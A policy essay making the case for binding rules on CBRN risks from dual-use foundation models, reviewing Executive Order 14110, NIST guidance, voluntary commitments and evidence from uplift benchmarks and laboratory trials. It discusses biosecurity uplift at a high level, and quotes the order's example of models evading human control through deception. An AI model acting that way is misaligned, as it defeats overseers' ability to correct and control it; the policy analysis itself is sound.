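# Mandatory safety and security requirements for dual-use foundation models: the case for binding rules on CBRN risks

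## What dual-use models and binding rules are

Mandatory safety and security requirements for dual-use foundation models are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Some are in force, but many are only proposals. Much of the argument for them concerns the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer under such duties would have to find out whether its model could help someone make one of these weapons, make that help harder to get, and protect the model from theft. Supporters argue that managing a danger this large should not be left to each company's judgement. Critics reply that the danger is smaller than it looks, or that voluntary commitments and existing law deal with it more cheaply.

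### Models, weights, safeguards and weapons

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program or explain a chemistry paper. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Commerce Department, adopts a definition of weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. The weights are stored in computer files, which people can copy like any other file. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further to change how it behaves. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can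 download. Others keep the weights on their own servers, so users send requests and receive answers without holding the model.

A safeguard is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five kinds. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model further to refuse certain requests. They test the model before release and use the results to help set the terms of release. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and restrict who has access. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

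Chemical weapons injure or kill through toxic substances. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or the toxins that living things produce, and a contagious agent can spread far beyond the people it first infects. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon gets its force from a nuclear reaction. The obstacles to building these weapons differ considerably. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is obtaining the material. A model that supplies know-how matters more for weapons where know-how is the larger obstacle.

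"Dual-use" is an older term for technology with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced AI to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics that fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In biology, much of the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a vaccine could also help someone cause harm. The relevant measure for policy is therefore uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available resources.

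### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The phrase "dual-use foundation model" entered US policy through *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 3(k) of the official text, published in the Federal Register, defines the term.

Its opening clauses describe a model "trained on broad data", which excludes a system built for one narrow job. The model "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label each example by hand. It also contains "at least tens of billions of parameters" and is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".

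The size requirement fits poorly with the order's purpose because biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on data such as gene or protein sequences, can be much smaller. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open-weight models, recommended discussing sufficiently capable tools of this kind alongside dual-use foundation models, whatever their size. The order partly addressed the gap by setting a lower threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

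Then comes the clause about danger. The model must exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Three examples follow:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
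- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

These are examples, so other serious risks could also qualify a model. The CBRN example is fairly demanding because the model must "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts. The wording on modification also widens the definition by including models that lack a dangerous ability today but would gain it after a little further training.

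Under the definition's closing sentence, a model still qualifies if its developer supplies it with safeguards meant to block the unsafe capabilities. The definition therefore depends on what the model can do, including what it has been trained to refuse. Without that sentence, a developer could have avoided the order by pointing to safeguards whose strength was in question.

In its report, NTIA used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, but noted that others use the shorter term more broadly and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. The distinction is worth keeping because most foundation models are of no use to a weapon-maker, and few people propose CBRN rules for them.

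### What the order required, and what remains

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of his executive order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected those weights. Finally, they had to share the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on whether its model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use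 biological weapons.

Biden's order left the question of binding safety rules for later. Section 4.2 set no safety standard that models had to meet and gave no official the power to stop a release. On CBRN risks, the order mostly commissioned studies, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Secretary of Homeland Security was to report on which types of model might pose these risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee them, including through requirements for safety evaluations.

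On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had created the reporting duty, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. A president could end the reporting duty alone because it rested on an executive order, whereas repealing a statute would have required an act of Congress.

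Although the order is no longer in force, the term still appears in a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) quotes Biden's definition in a footnote. It is voluntary guidance, addressed mainly to the companies that first develop a model. It advises them to identify how someone might misuse the model, plan for those misuses, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose how they manage all this. The guidance applies to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, which is close to uplift.

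NIST released this second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. Comments closed that March, and their processing is the last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a technology policy tracker. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

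### Safety duties and security duties

Biden's reporting rule covered two easily confused kinds of protection, safety and security. A safety duty concerns what the model will do for a user, and includes testing whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon and blocking that help. A security duty protects the model from theft by requiring the developer to guard the weights against hackers, foreign intelligence services and its own dishonest employees. The NIST draft also treats preventing unauthorized access and reducing misuse risk as separate objectives.

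A developer can do well at security and badly at safety, or the reverse. A model whose weights are well protected may still answer a customer's dangerous question. If a model refuses every such question, that offers little protection once someone steals the weights because, as NTIA explained, direct access lets people remove the safety features with far less money and skill than it takes to train a new model.

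The meanings of "AI safety" and "AI security" vary. The Congressional Research Service, for instance, uses "AI safety" for work such as aligning models with human values, and "AI security" for protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. Neither term, as defined this way, clearly covers preventing the misuse of AI for weapons.

### Promises, disclosure, standards and permission

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce. A voluntary promise is not binding in this sense, because breaking it carries no penalty of its own. The current example of such a promise is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 29, 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the White House. The companies agreed to adopt internal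 controls, have an external auditor assess those controls, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The federal review of new models is voluntary too. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before wider release. The order covers models based on their cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model whose only danger is its knowledge of biology.

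Binding rules vary in how much they demand. A duty to disclose requires a developer to reveal what it is doing but lets it continue; section 4.2 of Biden's order worked this way. A duty to meet a standard goes further and requires particular conduct or a particular result. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety testing, as CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, noted in comparing it with the American approach. Some bills would also set standards, such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and which OpenAI supports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

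The strictest binding rules bar a developer from releasing a model until an authority approves it. Nuclear power plants in the United States already need a federal licence to operate. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants the government to have a related power over AI, which is "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk".

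### The argument in five premises

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, briefly makes the case for binding rules. Companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. For nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, by contrast, the government defines the hazard and independent examiners verify the safeguards. The full argument, when limited to CBRN risks, has five premises, all of which are necessary.

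1. *Models give, or will soon give, material uplift towards CBRN weapons.* A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift. In 2024 NTIA could still write that no model did better than the open internet. By 2026, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers and government institutes were treating a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The premise would fail if careful trials showed that people with a model got no further than people without one. It would also fail if models helped only with the easy steps. Weapons take materials, equipment and practical skill, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute cautioned that controls on physical materials may do more to determine the real risk than models do.

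2. *The harm is so large and irreversible that the law must prevent it, because compensation afterwards would be no remedy.* With most products the law can wait. Someone gets hurt and sues, and the prospect of paying keeps manufacturers careful. This works badly for an attack that kills thousands of people, since money does not restore the dead and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Evidence that plausible attacks would stay small enough for courts and insurers to handle would defeat the premise. It could also hold for some of the four weapon types and fail for others: a contagious disease fits it better than a contained chemical release.

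3. *Voluntary promises and liability will not make every relevant developer take precautions.* The important word is "every". If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, however careful its competitors have been. The Congressional Research Service sees a gap of this kind in the June 2026 review scheme, should major developers decline to take part. To defeat the premise, a critic would have to show that reputation, promises and the fear of lawsuits already restrain the least careful developer whose model is capable enough to matter. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, regards the September accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability,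 regulation and an end to the present race between developers would reduce the risks.

4. *Effective precautions exist, and legislators can write them into law.* This is the premise on which the government's own guidance is least reassuring. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and found few techniques for judging whether they would hold up under real conditions. Precautions do not have to be perfect to be effective; it may be enough to stop most would-be attackers or to slow them down. But if determined users can get round the safeguards at little cost, or if tests cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, a legal duty would produce paperwork and little else. The premise would also fail if good practice changed faster than any legal text could follow.

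5. *Rules limited to CBRN risks cost less than the harm they avert.* Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack that a model materially assists, *q* the same chance once the rules are in force, *H* the harm from such an attack and *C* the yearly cost of the rules. The premise is then that (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the harm would be $1 trillion and that the rules cut the yearly chance from 0.5% to 0.4%. They would avert an expected $1 billion a year and would be worth having at any lower cost. Nobody knows the true values, and *C* has to include delayed medical research and lost competition as well as compliance staff. The premise fails if those costs are larger than supporters think, or if some cheaper measure, such as tighter control of materials, would achieve the same reduction. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI,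 takes the first line in its broadest form, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

The conclusion is that the law should require developers of dual-use foundation models to test them for CBRN capabilities, build in safeguards against misuse and protect the weights from theft, and that a public authority should be able to enforce these duties. How strict the duties should be depends on how developers would respond. Requiring them to disclose test results might be enough if outside scrutiny would make them behave well. But if some would release a dangerous model anyway and pay the fine, only requiring permission before release could stop them in time.

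## Whether AI models make it easier to build CBRN weapons

Three kinds of evidence bear on the first premise, that models give or will soon give material uplift. Knowledge benchmarks are written tests of how much a model knows. Uplift trials come closest to measuring uplift, because they compare people who have a model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Developers' risk determinations are decisions about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires more protection. These decisions draw on benchmarks and trials, but they also reflect how cautious the company chooses to be.

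Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. The age of the models also matters because the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models can provide considerably more information.

### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Of these, 172 include images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones, so guessing rarely works.

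Human experts average about 22% on the test when given 15 to 30 minutes per question and allowed any resource except AI and colleagues. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that when the test appeared in 2025, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. (An LLM, or large language model, is a foundation model that works mainly with text.) In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

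A high score is evidence of practical knowledge that used to be scarce, but it does not show that anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the text-only questions, likewise says that the VCT measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A low score would be more conclusive, because a model that cannot answer such questions is unlikely to help much in a laboratory.

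Other benchmarks show a similar trend. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on several benchmarks, which range from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models. Some newer models still score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky questions, and refusals lower the score. A lower score can therefore reflect stronger safeguards without any loss of knowledge.

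Some benchmark results are hard to interpret even as measures of knowledge. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell.

### Trials on paper and on screen

In the best-known early uplift study, a red-team exercise published in January 2024, the US research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. The result was consistent with NTIA's conclusion that year that models did no better than the open internet, but the study tested models from 2023.

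Developers were slow to run their own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly. With groups this small, a few unusually able people could change the result substantially.

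Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the company Scale AI, ran a larger study with 57 biology novices and the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked through tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

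Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the study's written questions, including the VCT, and they alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 participants did programming and design tasks. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task (53.4% with them, 58.2% without), for which everybody had received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that finding the paper would have been the hard part. If so, much of the uplift in on-screen tasks comes from finding and digesting published knowledge. However, this task's results are less reliable than the rest because the instructions contained a mistake and the models refused some requests.

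The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while the novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently overruled good answers or failed to ask for them.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the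 study's two funders and had no authority over its design.

The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants to use the equipment or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained useless ones. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Assessors did not know which group had made the samples.

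Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

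So few participants in either group finished that the trial cannot prove that models do not help, although many people have read it that way. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimates that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the success rate, to 2.62. Very large uplift from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, at least for novices on tasks like these, but modest uplift and no uplift both remain possible.

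### Why high scores did not carry over to the bench

Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down and mostly learned by practice, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Even a perfect description from a model would not be enough to teach someone these skills. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

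But tacit skill was not the only obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. The first step of that task, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right. By their last attempt, just 29 were using a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

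On this count, 31 people had gone wrong before their manual skill could affect the result, and 17 failed later. This was partly because the models often gave incorrect advice. Among those with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, much higher than the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that the other 31 might have failed at the lab work anyway. People who choose a good plan may also be better at lab work, in which case 41% overstates how often the whole group would succeed with a workable plan.

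How much a model helps also depends on how novices use it. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details are relevant, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and that heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

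Materials, equipment and time are separate barriers, and the trial mostly removed them. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and reagents and paid participants by the hour, whereas an attacker would have to arrange all this without attracting attention. The trial was harder than a real attempt in other respects, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject between sessions. A determined person could take a year.

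Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on their laboratory experience at SecureBio to answer the sceptics. They object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions, or to diagnose an undocumented failure, can take years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which many students acquire. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

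Both sides can cite the Active Site trial. Its designers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill, yet more than half of the participants without AI models managed it. But only about one person in seventeen completed the whole core sequence, even with the laboratory provided. The disagreement is therefore about whether basic skills are enough for a mass-casualty attack. The degree figures do not settle that, because most of those students had teachers.

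### Newer models, agents and automated laboratories

If wrong advice held the novices back, better models should help them more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and cope better with badly written questions. This removes one possible cause of the poor results in 2025. But these findings concern the quality of advice, and only a new trial in which people do the lab work could show how much the better advice improves their results.

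Anthropic's tests in 2026 involved newer models but very few people, and all the work took place on paper. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic asked five teams of three to develop a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team combined a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production, the most physical stages. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison group for this exercise, so the reported uplift is the participants' own judgment of how much the model helped.

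A second exercise paired six biologists with experts in using models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant diseases and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, which suggested that Mythos 5 had made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five biologists and Mythos 5.1, and the specialists came out slightly ahead. It seems unlikely that the newer model was worse at the task, because with only five or six pairs the result can depend on who takes part.

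Red-teamers who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it began with optimistic plans and revised them readily when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. Hong and colleagues suspected the same weakness in 2025. Models may have become much better at advising people who already know the field while improving more slowly at teaching those who do not.

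Agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could make up for the user's inexperience. On a benchmark for agents in biology, the best models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to Congress by Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reports that the resulting code ran in a real laboratory. It also describes laboratories that researchers can rent and operate remotely, and a $47 million US government contract for a fully autonomous one. A machine that handles the samples makes the operator's manual skill less important, but an attacker would need access to the machine, and its owner could refuse. This is a reason to expect the gap to narrow, though no trial has yet measured it.

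### What developers have concluded

Developers began to make precautionary determinations in 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic applied stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training who wanted to develop CBRN weapons. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that browses the web and runs code, the company decided to treat the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It did so while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to a would-be attacker. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

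Neither decision establishes that the model gives uplift. A company that cannot rule out a danger may reasonably act as if it were real, especially if the precaution is not burdensome. Anyone who cites these decisions as proof of the first premise is therefore claiming more than the companies did.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and then use them. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

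Anthropic treated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it found it hard to be fully confident that they did. It placed both below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before in the case of Mythos 5. It thought that model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon. It cited a shortage of new ideas and poor strategic judgement as reasons against a CB-2 rating.

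Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, which states that the company's assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards for general release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 supports a more cautious claim, that the model saves experts substantial time and that uplift to people with basic training is likely enough to guard against. Anthropic judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability, but was unsure how much the model might speed up those with expertise.

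The evidence behind the determinations is thin in places. For Mythos 5.1, expert testers rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Of the three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls below CB-2. It criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and for disclosing no third-party check of its conclusions on chemical and biological risk. Anthropic also writes the thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the one for novel weapons.

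Because of these weaknesses, the evidence could overstate or understate the risk. Anthropic released two more models in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the version open to all users, so the company still considers the underlying abilities dangerous enough to restrict.

### Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

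The evidence that AI models make CBRN weapons easier to build varies greatly by type of weapon and is strongest for biological weapons. The starting material for a biological weapon can reproduce, so a large part of what an attacker lacks is know-how and laboratory skill. Models now supply much of the know-how.

Biological design tools are a second source of risk. Chatbots could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while design tools, according to Pannu, may raise "the ceiling of harm" by helping skilled people create biological agents more harmful than those found in nature. Researchers have already used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and the viruses worked in the laboratory. Such tools still perform unevenly, and their developers often release them without basic safety assessments. The novice trials provide little evidence about this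 risk, since the people who could exploit it already know how to work in a laboratory.

The evidence on chemical weapons is thinner but not reassuring. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 rated its uplift at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the biologists' median rating. Anthropic also ran a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. The model group showed significant uplift, though the comparison group was very small. The resulting plans looked plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, which the model could not solve. The model also made arithmetic mistakes that users had to check for.

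MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts a much-repeated example in which an AI drug-discovery system, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The molecules were only designs on a computer, and someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make a candidate in quantity without being poisoned, and find a way to deliver it. Attackers did not lack ideas for toxic substances, so a longer list gives little uplift by itself.

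Building a radiological weapon takes little advanced knowledge once someone has a strong enough radioactive source. The hard part is getting the source, which hospitals, industrial firms and regulators guard and a model cannot provide. A model's advice on finding or stealing one might help slightly, as it might with many other crimes.

Nuclear material is even harder to obtain, because making enriched uranium or plutonium takes industrial plants that few organisations other than states can build or hide. A model might help a state's engineers work faster, but most arguments for CBRN rules concern lone attackers or small groups. None of the uplift trials described above tested radiological or nuclear work, and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover neither. The first premise is therefore well supported for biological weapons, plausible for chemical weapons and largely unsupported for radiological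 and nuclear weapons.

### How much uplift matters if few people try

Sceptics also argue that even a real improvement in an attacker's chances may add little to the total risk, because very few people want to cause mass death with a biological weapon and fewer still make a serious attempt. This argument does not depend on the trials. MIT Technology Review Japan reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

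Let *N* be the number of serious attempts a year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds without a model, and *r* the factor by which a model multiplies that chance. Models then add *N* × *s* × (*r* − 1) successful attacks a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one serious attempt every five years, with a 1% chance of success without a model. If *r* is 1.4, the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, models add one successful attack every 1,250 years. If *r* is 2.6, they add one about every 310 years. A factor measured on separate laboratory tasks may not hold for a whole attack.

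These long intervals have to be weighed against the size of the harm. If an attack did $1 trillion of damage, one extra attack in 1,250 years would cost an average of $800 million a year. The calculation also holds *N* fixed, although patient, constantly available advice from a model might encourage people to try who would otherwise have given up. If models doubled the number of attempts and *r* stayed at 1.4, they would add one attack in about 280 years, which is slightly worse than if *r* rose to 2.6 with no new attempts. Uplift trials cannot detect this effect because researchers recruit the participants and assign them the task.

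Most of the public argument has been about novices, but there is a little evidence that trained scientists also use AI models for work that could support a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked researchers whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Such research can also have a legitimate purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone intended an attack. A trained scientist already has the laboratory skills that the Active Site participants lacked, and can spot many of a model's mistakes. Trained scientists are far fewer than novices, but each would probably gain more from the same model.

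## Why rules might single out CBRN risks

AI models can also help people commit fraud or spread lies, and the law mostly deals with those harms after they happen. One reason to treat CBRN weapons differently is that no compensation could make up for a mass-casualty attack. Supporters of narrow rules add that the victims never agreed to the risk, that the weapons are already illegal, and that politicians of both parties want to keep them from people who would misuse them.

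### The case for a narrow scope

The case for singling out CBRN risks is strongest for contagious disease, because a pandemic can kill millions of people and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. A nuclear explosion would be just as irreversible, but there is little evidence that models make one more likely. A chemical release usually stays near its source, though in a crowded place it could still kill hundreds. A radiological device would probably kill few people directly. Most of the damage would be contamination, which can be partly repaired with money.

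Together with the evidence on uplift, this supports rules on biological weapons strongly, rules on chemical weapons fairly well, and rules on radiological and nuclear weapons only weakly. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, comes close to a biology-only position. It asks Congress for narrow legislation against pathogens "capable of causing a global mass-casualty event", so that other uses of AI in biology can advance quickly. A CBRN rule is broader, but the added scope may impose little extra burden, since a model that gives no useful help with nuclear material needs no elaborate safeguards to prevent such help.

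Most of the people killed in a CBRN attack would never have dealt with the developer of the model used in it. When a product is faulty, its buyers usually suffer and can go elsewhere, which gives the seller a reason to fix it. An attacker wants the dangerous capability, and the victims are not customers, so the market puts little pressure on the developer to remove it. This is a good argument for regulation, but not for singling out CBRN weapons, because the victims of fraud and hacking have often never dealt with the developer either.

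Existing legal bans help set CBRN weapons apart from other risks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid member states to develop or stockpile biological and chemical weapons. The treaties on nuclear weapons are less complete, and none deals specifically with radiological weapons. US federal law, however, makes it a crime for private individuals to build any of the four. Legislators therefore do not have to decide whether building such a weapon is wrong, and a model that refuses to help build one does not deprive any lawful customer. By contrast, security specialists lawfully write hacking tools to test defences. But the bans do not settle which questions a model should answer, because the biological convention permits research for protective and other peaceful purposes, and much of that research uses the same knowledge as weapons development.

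In April 2024, two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in publishing a framework for extreme AI risks. Their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed), presented a narrow scope as a way to protect national security without hampering American innovation. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, far short of a majority, and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both proposals also cover more than CBRN weapons, so they are evidence of agreement about catastrophic risk in general.

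### Three ways to word the risk

The senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents (2024), names four risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. It omits radiological weapons and includes cyberattacks, so even this narrow proposal was not limited to CBRN. A licensing review would have considered only those four risks, while the oversight body would have reported to Congress on new ones. The framework does not specify how much help a model must give, or how many people must be in danger, for a risk to count. Naming the risks was enough for a proposal meant to start a discussion, and it never became law, but developers who have to comply with a statute need such thresholds.

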